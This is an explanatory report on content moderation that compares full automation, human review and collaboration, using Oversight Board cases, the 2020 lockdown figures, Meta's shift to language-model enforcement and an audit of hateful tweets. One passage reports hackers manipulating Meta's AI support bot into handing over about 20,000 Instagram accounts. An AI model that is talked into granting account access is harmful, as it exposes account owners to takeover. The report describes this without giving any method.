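# Human Review, Full Automation and Collaboration in Content Moderation

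## How moderation decisions are made and why some are socially sensitive

Content moderation means deciding what may stay on an online platform. It includes removing posts, labelling them, making them harder to find, and suspending the accounts behind them. Companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pay reviewers to judge content against the company's rules. On services made up of separate communities, such as Reddit and Discord, unpaid volunteer moderators also enforce their own group's rules. In *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) describe a tiered system in which reviewers apply rules that hold across the whole platform and volunteers apply rules that may make sense only in one community.

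Software does a large part of content moderation. Meta reported in 2023 that people post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and that for most kinds of violation its technology found over 90% of the content the company acted on before anyone reported it. Deciding what to do about a post is a separate job, which platforms can divide between people and software in several ways. How they divide it matters most when the meaning of a post depends on who is speaking and to whom.

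### One post, from detection to appeal

In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina published a poem as a carousel, a set of eight images that readers swipe through. The images criticised President Javier Milei's government and called on readers to protest. The second contained "puto" and "trava", slurs for gay men and trans women that some of the people they insult have reclaimed as names for themselves. The user eventually appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions and can overrule them. The Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* provides a public record of each step in the case.

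Moderation technology began with detection, which *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) divides into matching and prediction. A matching system computes a short fingerprint of each uploaded file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already judged. Perceptual hashes are useful here because they record features a person would notice, such as the corners in an image, so a cropped or recoloured copy still matches. Prediction is for content that nobody has judged before. A model learns from posts that people have labelled, then estimates how likely a new post is to belong to a category such as hate speech. A newer method, policy-as-prompt, gives a language model the written rules and instructs it to apply them to each post.

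A predictive model usually gives each post a score, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it has chosen. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) distinguishes the model, which makes the prediction, from the enforcement system, which then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a reviewer. A platform can set more than one threshold. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that software might remove a post when a violation was nearly certain, while less certain cases went to people. Meta orders the reviewers' queue by severity, by how fast a post is spreading and by how likely it is to break a rule. Using a model's scores to choose which posts people review first, while leaving the decision to those people, is called triage.

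A day after the poem went up, Meta's systems flagged the second image and sent it to a reviewer. They did not flag the fourth image, which contained one of the same slurs. The reviewer could see only the flagged image and judged that it broke the policy on hateful conduct. Meta removed the image and put a strike, a recorded violation, on the user's account. The user appealed the same day, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta's policy experts looked at all eight images only after the Board selected the case. They then restored the removed image and cancelled the strike.

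A platform also has to tell users what it has done. A poem with a piece missing may mean something its author never intended, so the Board suggested that Meta notify users when it removes part of a carousel and let them amend or delete the rest.

People can take part at four points on this path, by writing the rules and setting the thresholds before any post arrives, deciding on individual posts, hearing appeals, or auditing the results. Two reviewers handled the poem, one at the first decision and one on appeal, and neither reached the right decision. The error came from earlier choices about what a reviewer could see and consider. The Board found it "virtually impossible" to read the slurs correctly without the whole carousel, and noted that Meta's internal guidance also kept reviewers from using context to work out intent.

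Auditing gets less attention than the other three, and what an audit can reveal depends on what it samples. To measure prevalence, Facebook (2019) sampled content in proportion to how often people saw it, so the sample could include harmful posts that every detector had missed. The method cannot detect wrongful removals, because removed posts get no more views. In 2024 the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of reviewers and automated systems in a form that allows comparison between languages. According to the Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta has since launched a new system of metrics but had not shared data from it by June 2026.

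### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the detector flags. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a listed slur, 200 of them break the rule, and a model scores each post between 0 and 1. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

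| Threshold | Posts flagged | Flagged and rule-breaking | Precision | Recall | Flagged wrongly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 45% | 10 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 75% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 360 | 180 | 50% | 90% | 180 | 20 |

Lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall, since every post above the old threshold is still above the new one. It usually reduces precision, because the newly flagged posts have lower scores and are generally less likely to break the rule. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 flags 100 more posts, of which 60 break the rule. Lowering it again to 0.5 flags another 160, of which only 30 do. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so a platform that wants to raise both precision and recall needs a better model or more information about each post.

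The same model can also do much worse in one community than in another. At the 0.7 threshold, it wrongly flags 50 of the 800 innocent posts, or one in 16. A community that mostly uses the word in its reclaimed sense might have only 20 rule-breaking posts in 1,000. If the error rates stay the same, the model catches 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags about 61 of the other 980. With the same rule, model and threshold, precision drops from 75% to about 20%, which means about four out of five flags in that community are mistakes.

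Whoever sets a threshold decides how many wrongful removals are acceptable for each violation caught, so the threshold is a policy decision, although it seldom appears in the published policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, make this point about OpenAI's moderation tool, which returns a probability for each category of harm. The category definitions are public, but the threshold that turns a probability into a decision is not.

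### What makes enforcement socially sensitive

Some enforcement raises few of these difficulties. Platforms use PhotoDNA, a Microsoft matching tool, to check uploads against a database of known child abuse images. Someone has already judged each image in the database, no change of speaker or caption would make one acceptable, and hardly anyone disputes the rule. Spam is a little less clear-cut. Gorwa and colleagues point out that whether a message is unsolicited depends on context, but filters have become good enough that most people no longer think about the question.

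Enforcement is socially sensitive when the right decision depends on who speaks, to whom and in what setting, and when reasonable people disagree about the norm. The type of rule and the technology used to enforce it are only rough guides to how sensitive a decision is. Matching relies on earlier human judgements, which makes it look safer than prediction, but it shows only that two files are alike. YouTube's copyright system can recognise a film clip but cannot tell whether the uploader was making a parody, which the law may protect.

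Facebook has traditionally allowed terrorist imagery when a reputable news organisation uses it or when the person posting condemns the group, so the same footage can be propaganda or evidence depending on the account. Gorwa and colleagues describe how automated systems removed thousands of YouTube videos that activists and civil society groups had uploaded to document atrocities in the Syrian civil war. Meta illustrates a similar difficulty with health posts by showing a misleading public-health headline beside a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A matching system loose enough to catch screenshots of the false version may also remove the true one.

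With hate speech, the disagreement extends to the labels in research datasets. In *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) report that researchers define the term so differently that their datasets are incompatible, and that one group of researchers questioned 10–15% of the human labels in two widely used datasets. Precision and recall are calculated by comparing a classifier's output with labels that are treated as correct. If the labelers disagree, a high score means that the classifier agrees with whichever labelers the developer chose to follow.

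Reclaimed slurs combine all of these problems. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans slurs but allows them when people use them about themselves or in an empowering way, so whoever applies the rule has to consider who is speaking. The text often doesn't show this. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance and Chang, 2026) collected judgements from members of the relevant communities on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. The data did not show whether the writers belonged to those communities, so the annotators had to assume that they did. The study then tested eight language-model systems on the same posts. None agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were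 old by late 2026. Newer ones may well read tone better, but they would still need to know who was speaking. A platform often has some of that information in the account's profile and earlier posts, and can choose whether to give it to the model.

These errors also occur outside test sets. In June 2026 the Oversight Board published five cases from five countries in which Meta had removed posts that used slurs self-referentially or positively. One was a video about a nineteenth-century Dalit revolutionary whose name includes a caste term that Dalits have reclaimed. Another was a comment in Ecuador greeting a friend as "my cholo". Meta restored all five posts after the Board raised them. Because the Board picks its cases, they don't indicate how common the mistake is, but it occurred in several languages under a policy that expressly permits such speech.

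### Three ways to divide the work

In November 2021, an Instagram account devoted to queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures of words used against effeminate men, with a caption explaining that the aim was to reclaim the words. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) recounts that five reviewers, all fluent in Arabic, judged the post in turn following user reports and appeals. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld that removal. Meta could not explain the three wrong decisions because it did not require reviewers to record their reasons. It restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and escalated it.

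Under full automation, software detects content and decides what happens to it without prior human review. A report about the Arabic post would only prompt the software to score it again. If the score passed the threshold, the software would remove the post within seconds. A good model might take the caption into account and leave the post up, while a cruder one would react to the listed words. In either case, a person would consider the post only on appeal, if the user filed one and the platform had people to review it.

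Human-in-the-loop moderation is any arrangement in which a person takes part in decisions that software has prepared or made. The term is so broad that it gives little indication of how much influence the person has. Its narrowest form is verification review, in which the person only confirms or rejects the software's output. For example, a reviewer would see a flagged picture with the suggested violation "slur" and choose yes or no. The reviewer does make a choice, but someone else has already framed the question, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion (automation bias). The reviewer also cannot ask to see the rest of the carousel or point out that the slur list is a poor fit for the dialect. The Argentine poem went through a very similar process.

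In collaborative moderation, people set where the software may act, decide disputed cases and can change the rules, while the software sorts posts, retrieves information and carries out decisions. For the Arabic post, people who knew the community might have decided in advance that the software could act alone on a slur aimed at a named user, but not on a post discussing the word. Setting such limits beforehand is called conditional delegation, which *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) presents as a way for moderators to decide when to trust a model. The software would then gather the caption, all the pictures and the account's description, and pass them to someone who knew how speakers of that dialect use the words. If the same mistake kept happening, that person could get the rule or the threshold changed. This costs more per post, so a platform could afford it only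 for a small share of them.

### The case for software and the case for people

Volume and speed are the obvious arguments for automation. In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch mosque attack of March 2019, users tried to upload the gunman's video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts before the video appeared, which no team of reviewers could have done. Consistency is another argument. In the Arabic case, five people applied one policy to one post and kept reversing each other. A fixed model with a fixed threshold would at least treat identical posts alike, although it would also repeat any mistake on all of them.

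Moderation also harms the people who review content. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Gillespie (2020) doubted that platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively. But *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) quotes Gillespie's concession that, given this harm, there may be "simply no other ethical way to do it" than automation, even if the result is poor.

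The case for human judgement rests on accountability as well as on context and contested norms. A decision is accountable when someone with power over it can be asked for reasons, can correct it and bears the consequences. Human review does not guarantee this, as the unrecorded reasons in the Arabic case show, but a platform can require a reviewer to explain a decision and let an appeal body reverse it. A model can also generate an explanation, but it cannot bear the consequences of being wrong, so a person still has to answer for what it does.

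Gorwa and colleagues raised three political objections to automated moderation in 2020, and better accuracy does not remove any of them. Automation makes an already secretive process harder to inspect. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a person or a program made a decision. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a study of the social network Bluesky, had to infer this from timing, treating labels that arrived within seconds as probably automated. Automation can also entrench unfairness, since even a perfectly accurate classifier applies one definition of offence to groups that define it differently. And when enforcement runs smoothly in the background, people may stop noticing that someone chose the rules. This objection is the most speculative of the three, but it would apply most strongly to a system that worked well.

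*Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024) reports Gillespie's view that only humans should make the kind of judgement that includes the power to ban a user. Meta makes a weaker commitment in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026. It reserves high-impact decisions for people, but its example is the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account, which comes after the user has already lost the account.

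## When platforms replaced reviewers: the 2020 lockdowns and Meta since 2025

Large platforms have twice moved much of their review work from people to software within a few months. The pandemic forced the first shift in spring 2020, while Meta is making the current one by choice and with far better models. The 2020 figures are still useful because the companies published counts from before, during and after the change, which give some idea of what the missing reviewers had been contributing.

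### YouTube removed too much and Facebook too little

In mid-March 2020 Facebook sent its reviewers home. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, warned reporters that month that moderation might be "a little less effective in the near term". On a press call in May, Facebook (2020) said that a smaller group of full-time employees, also at home, had taken over the work until most of the contractors who normally did it could work remotely.

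YouTube told video creators the same month that software would start removing some content without human review. In *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*, Google, YouTube's parent company, warned that its automated systems were not always as accurate as people, so YouTube might remove some videos that broke no rules, and appeals might take longer.

Before the 2020 lockdowns, YouTube's software flagged videos and reviewers decided what to do with them, clearing millions every quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced after losing most of its review capacity. It could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, leaving up many videos that broke the rules, or let software remove flagged videos directly, including some innocent ones. YouTube chose the second option. For violent extremism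 and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. They included dares and challenges posted innocently that might endanger children.

The removal counts below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), and the appeal figures come from BBC News' *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020). The last row is the number of appeals multiplied by the success rate.

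| YouTube, 2020 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated (approximate) | 41,000 | 163,000 |

YouTube said removals more than doubled, although they rose 87% by these figures. Reinstatements rose about fourfold. Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second quarter. By then, an appeal was often the first time a human reviewer had seen the video, whereas before the lockdowns it was often a second human review.

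The total number of wrongful removals is unknown. YouTube reinstated about 163,000 videos, or 1.4% of those removed, which gives a minimum. If the videos that nobody appealed were wrongly removed as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.7 million. That is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But many uploaders had little reason to appeal even a wrongful removal, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes for removals without human review unless it was very confident of a violation, and three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer.

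Facebook kept people in charge of its most sensitive decisions, and with fewer reviewers it made fewer of those decisions. Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president for integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company had taken less action on suicide and self-injury content on both Facebook and Instagram, and on child nudity and sexual exploitation content on Instagram. The table combines counts from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) with third-quarter figures and slightly revised second-quarter figures from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

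| Items acted on, 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |
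| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Gizmodo (2020) reported that action on suicide and self-injury content on Facebook fell from 1.7 million items to 911,000. The reviewers' absence cannot explain the whole decline, because the figure had already fallen from 5 million at the end of 2019, and reviewers went home only in the last two weeks of the first quarter. The Instagram figures are better evidence because they dropped by almost four-fifths and then returned to their earlier level once many reviewers were working again. People may also have posted less of this material that spring, but Rosen attributed the decline to the shortage of reviewers. Rosen added that the company had prioritized the most harmful posts in these categories, so the ones it missed may have been less severe on average.

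Rosen explained that Facebook also relied on reviewers to help improve the technology that finds identical and near-identical copies of self-injury and child exploitation content. If nobody reviews the original, the software can miss its copies too.

Hate speech is the most socially sensitive category in the table and the hardest to interpret. Facebook had expanded its automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese and improved its detection in English, and the amount of hate speech it acted on more than doubled in one quarter. The share it found before any user reported it rose from 89% to 95%, but that figure does not measure whether the removals were right. Appeals, the main check on wrongful removals, would normally give a rough indication. Facebook cut them back just as removals surged, and Gizmodo noted that almost nobody got the chance to appeal that quarter. Users could still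 register their disagreement, and Facebook reviewed many of those complaints and restored some posts.

Both companies were short of reviewers, but they made opposite errors because they handled posts awaiting review differently. YouTube let software decide, which made a larger share of its removals wrong, while Facebook waited for human reviewers in its most sensitive categories and caught a smaller share of the violations there.

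### What they kept afterwards

By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter. He wanted trained people to make the more nuanced decisions, especially on hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

Facebook had many reviewers working from home by August and a smaller number in the office. Its review capacity was still below normal in the autumn, so it sent human reviewers the most sensitive material first, including suicide, self-injury and child nudity. It also promised an outside audit of its enforcement figures, starting in 2021.

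Neither company gave up the automation it had added. A month into the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the emergency measures should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. Six years later, EFF (2026) concluded that automated moderation had become a permanent part of how platforms govern speech and that many of the safeguards it had asked for were still missing.

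The classifiers of 2020 could not judge a caption and a picture together as current language models can, so the failures of 2020 are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model will be wrong. They are better evidence of how much moderation depends on human reviewers, who had been clearing false alarms, judging new material and hearing appeals. The companies noticed this dependence when that work stopped.

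### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

Meta's current approach dates from January 2025, when it decided to remove less content. It loosened several rules, including some on immigration and gender identity, and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company would keep searching proactively for illegal and high-severity content but rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

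Meta soon reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the first quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% by the second. Some improvement is very likely, since a platform that stops automatically removing borderline posts should avoid many of its worst errors. But if these figures are counts of mistakes, they would fall when Meta removed fewer posts, even if its decisions were no more accurate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 15% of the removals are wrong, which makes 150,000 mistakes. If it then removes only 250,000 posts at the same error rate, it makes 37,500 mistakes, a 75% reduction, although each removal is just as likely to be wrong as before.

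Removing less content protects speech, since 112,500 posts that the platform would have wrongly removed now stay up. It also leaves up violations that the old system would have caught. Those affect prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, which Meta reported stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas in the first quarter.

### The denominator problem

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published in December, gave the company's first global figures for precision. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of this content, and its incorrect removals made up less than 0.1% of all content. It repeated the 0.1% figure among its highlights the following March.

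The figure is low mainly because most posts are never at risk of removal. Each uncontroversial holiday photo slightly lowers the percentage, regardless of how Meta treats the posts it flags. The three platforms below are invented. Each hosts a million posts and wrongly removes 800 of them.

| | Posts removed | Removed wrongly | Wrongful removals as a share of all posts | Wrongful removals as a share of removals |
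|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 8,000 | 800 | 0.08% | 10% |
| Platform B | 1,600 | 800 | 0.08% | 50% |
| Platform C | 900 | 800 | 0.08% | 89% |

All three platforms could truthfully say that they wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content, even though nearly nine out of ten removals on Platform C are mistakes.

Readers can check that Meta resembles Platform A because it published the second percentage in the same report. Precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, or about one wrong removal in ten by Meta's own account. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale reported at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is about 53 million mistakes in three months, or more than 570,000 a day, but well under 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted. The smaller percentage is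 useful to a user wondering whether their next post will be wrongly removed, but a user whose post has just been removed needs the precision figure.

Even the better figure is an average over very different kinds of content. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on 1.4 billion items of spam and 22.5 million of hate speech, a ratio of about 60 to one. If anything like that mix persists, and the average includes spam, decisions on hate speech will hardly affect it. Suppose that, of every 1,000 removals, a platform gets 93% of 950 fairly easy ones right, but only half of the 50 that depend on who is using a slur. Its overall precision is still 91%.

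The figure also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta says it estimates precision from samples (*Precision*, 2025). Both reviewers who handled the Argentine poem thought the image broke the rules. An auditor who saw only that same image might well have agreed, and the removal would have been counted as correct. How reviewers label samples also depends on their training and workflow. Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity and of graphic violence rose in the third quarter of 2025 largely because it had changed both.

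### What Meta tested before the switch

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take on much more of its content enforcement over the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside vendors and strengthen its internal teams. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as large language models and named Accenture as one of the vendors whose staff had been reviewing content. Meta promised to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and to switch only after the system had consistently outperformed existing methods in all its tests.

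The most impressive published result is for adult sexual solicitation, broadly posts that offer or ask for sex. Meta's system caught twice as much violating content as its review teams, and its error rate was more than 60% lower. If that rate refers to wrongly flagged posts, both precision and recall improved, which Meta could not have achieved by changing the threshold for flagging posts.

Meta did not publish the starting rate, however, so the 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%, which would describe very different systems. It also did not say how much time and context the reviewers had. This matters when comparing software with human judgement, because a reviewer who is given one image and a yes-or-no question is easy to outperform.

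The other results were about deception. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. Another cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. A third prevented an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer. In a broader test, a system that could recognise fake shopping sites reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7%. These are real benefits, and software is well suited to this work because it can connect many small signals faster than a person can.

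Most of these decisions also don't require anyone to settle a contested norm. Hardly anybody defends stealing passwords. Impersonation is a little harder, since a parody account can look fraudulent, and a filter for sexual solicitation could catch sex education. But Meta's announcement contained no test results for hate speech, bullying or political speech, where the speaker's identity and purpose matter most.

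Meta claimed that the systems can adapt to niche subcultures, regional code words and changing slang, in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Its example was a fake sporting-goods shop, which the system detected from a genuine logo beside unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. That shows an ability to use context, but not the kind that would help with a reclaimed slur.

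The public evidence for Meta's programme comes mainly from areas where automation was already least controversial. The new systems may still be better at moderating hate speech than the reviewers they replace, who have often lacked the time, information or local knowledge to judge such posts well. Meta may have unpublished results that show this.

Meta reserved several tasks for people: final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts, reports to law enforcement, writing the policies, and designing, training and evaluating the systems. It had said in December that human expertise would concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult areas. But the software has to detect that a post is difficult before it can send it to a person. A model may misclassify a reclaimed slur as an insult with high confidence, and then no reviewer sees the post unless its author appeals.

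### Half the reviews by June

The transition moved faster than "over the next few years" suggested. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models were already handling about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers. According to The Decoder's summary, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

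Some coverage omitted the qualification that the 90% target applies only to specific content formats. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a 90% target for review tasks generally. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) kept the qualification. A target for certain formats does not imply that people will review only a tenth of all disputed content, or that nine in ten reviewers will lose their jobs. The Decoder did report that layoffs had begun, especially among outside contractors.

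Meta said that in its tests since March, the models made 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing content policies and caught 10% more violations. One insider objected that the models were still removing harmless posts or quietly hiding them from other users, with too little oversight for such a rapid change. The Financial Times put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason for the change and pointed to quality.

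The June figure of 13% fewer errors than reviewers is much smaller than the 60% reduction Meta announced in March. The tests may have measured different things, but one likely explanation is that the June figure covers more policies, including some on which the models have little or no advantage. The models could even do worse than reviewers in one category and still make 13% fewer errors on average. At Meta's scale, a 13% reduction would still mean many fewer mistakes. It does not contradict the insider's complaint, because a system can make fewer errors than people and still remove many harmless posts.

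The models also learned from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder, so they may have picked up some of the reviewers' habits. Decisions like those of the five people who kept reversing each other over the Arabic post would give a model conflicting examples. Meanwhile, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, and test results for one model do not necessarily apply to another.

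Hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot, which the company had rolled out widely in March, into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, Hutchinson reported. The bot handles support requests and does not judge posts, so the breach does not measure moderation accuracy. But it shows that people will look for ways to manipulate an automated system that can act on accounts.

Meta's newest published figures cover the first half of 2026, including the period when the models took on much of this work. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram's figure had been "more than 87%" in the third quarter of 2025, so it seems to have improved. Facebook's had hardly changed, and neither platform showed signs of a collapse like YouTube's in 2020.

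Meta attributed one success in the same report directly to language models, which it said had closed gaps in enforcement against adult nudity on Facebook. The prevalence of nudity there fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Graphic violence became more common on both platforms, which Meta attributed to world events.

These are the best available numbers, and they support the programme. But they are global averages, so they cannot rule out worse results for a particular language or for reclaimed slurs. Meta may also have changed how it measures prevalence along with how it enforces its rules. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, Meta said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models enforce a rule and label the samples, they may miss the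 same posts both times, making prevalence look lower than it is. Meta could test for this by having well-informed people independently label some of the same samples.

Meta also disclosed in the March report that a bug had more than doubled false positives during a "very brief period" in late 2025. It did not say which posts were affected. When software carries out most decisions, one fault can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices, whereas a confused reviewer can handle only a limited number of posts a day.

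### What the Oversight Board asked for

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs responded within days of the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw potential for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and more violations caught than people could find alone. They also hoped for better moderation in poorly served languages and for reviewers to be spared some of the most disturbing material. The Board had been pressing Meta on several of these points for years, mostly over mistakes made by people and older software.

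They doubted how well language models would handle sarcasm, humour, coded language and crises that unfold faster than a company can adjust its systems, and they worried about bias and invented information. They were also uneasy about the models effectively deciding what people may say on a platform without human rights at the core of those decisions. They wanted technology companies to explain how they align their models with human rights standards.

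The co-chairs asked for regular audits based on actual performance, with people using the findings to retrain the models. Testing before deployment is not enough, because slang changes, conflicts break out and users learn to avoid the filters. The co-chairs also urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) in enough detail to show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They wanted independent oversight throughout the transition, which the Board offered to help provide.

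Such an audit would need to report precision and missed violations separately for each language and type of rule. For the socially sensitive rules, it would also need labels from people who could see the whole post and knew the community. Meta already samples its removals to estimate precision, so the extra work would mostly be drawing larger samples for small languages and finding people qualified to judge them.

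## Automated removal and human triage tested on a day of Twitter posts

Outsiders can rarely carry out the kind of audit the Oversight Board's co-chairs wanted, because platforms seldom let them sample posts at random. Twitter, now X, gave researchers unusually broad access to public tweets before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used one day of that data in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* to measure how much hate speech disappeared from Twitter and whether software, alone or with reviewers, could have removed more.

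### What happened to the hateful tweets

The audit began with every public tweet from a 24-hour period around 21 September 2022, about 375 million including retweets. Another research team had collected each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared. Tonneau and colleagues drew 45,000 original tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish). They drew another 45,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English, for a total of 540,000. Two-thirds of each sample was random. The other third favoured tweets that had quickly attracted likes, replies and shares, so it better reflects what people saw.

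Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. A tweet was hateful if it promoted violence against or directly attacked a protected group, such as one defined by race, religion or gender. Insults that did not target such a group were labelled offensive, and the hate speech policy allowed them. The first author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful.

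On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, with rates from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. There were about 225,000 hateful tweets a day across the eight languages, and roughly 11,000 of them threatened violence or called for it. Someone reading 200 tweets a day in the order they appeared would see a hateful one about every other day.

How much hate speech a study finds depends heavily on whom its policy protects. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labelled a smaller sample from the same day and counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech. It found that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, and about two-thirds of those attacked political groups. The 2026 audit applied Twitter's narrower policy and found 0.25%.

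In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, Tonneau and colleagues checked which were still online. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 144 (20.4%) were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Another 11.8% had disappeared individually, and it was unclear from the data whether Twitter or the users had deleted them. Twitter's own removal rate was therefore between 8.6% and 20.4%.

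By comparison, 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content were no longer available. Among tweets in the same language and from similar accounts, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hate speech was close to zero, although in other versions of the analysis it reached 3.3 points in the language samples and 5.5 points in the country samples, where India accounted for most of it.

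Twitter also doesn't seem to have prioritized the worst cases. Twelve of the 60 violent tweets were gone, the same share as for other hate speech, though a sample this small could only reveal a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. Tweets that all three annotators called hateful were no more likely to disappear than tweets that only one annotator called hateful. Hateful tweets with more early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

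The comparison with scams is weaker evidence of Twitter's priorities than it looks. Of the 83 scam tweets that disappeared, 78 did so because Twitter suspended the account. Scam accounts are often automated, and a platform can recognise them by their behaviour without judging what their tweets mean. When the researchers adjusted for account characteristics, including signs of automation, the gap between scams and neutral tweets shrank by about a quarter. Twitter's priorities may explain much of the remaining gap, but scams may also be easier to catch.

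Musk took over Twitter about five weeks after the tweets appeared, which also complicates the finding. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the inaction to the earlier management, whose moderation team was still in place for roughly the first month and left even obvious violent hate online. They also cite an earlier study of English tweets from 2020, which found that only 3.6% of hateful tweets were gone after a month.

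### Why no threshold worked

Tonneau and colleagues next tested full automation, in which software would remove every tweet it classified as hateful. They tested Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, and up to five popular open-source classifiers per language. They also tested GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI language model, by giving it a definition of hate speech and telling it to answer 1 or 0 for each tweet.

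A precision-recall curve shows a classifier's precision and recall at every threshold. Automatic removal needs at least one point on the curve where both are high. None of the classifiers had such a point in any language. In *HateDay*, which tested similar models on tweets from the same day, precision and recall never both exceeded 50% at the same threshold. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers, so it had a single point per language instead of a curve. Its recall was high, but its precision was very low.

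Average precision, the area under the curve, summarises these results in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that ranked tweets at random would score about 0.003 here, roughly the share of tweets that are hateful. Perspective API did best in all eight languages, but its average precision was only 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish.

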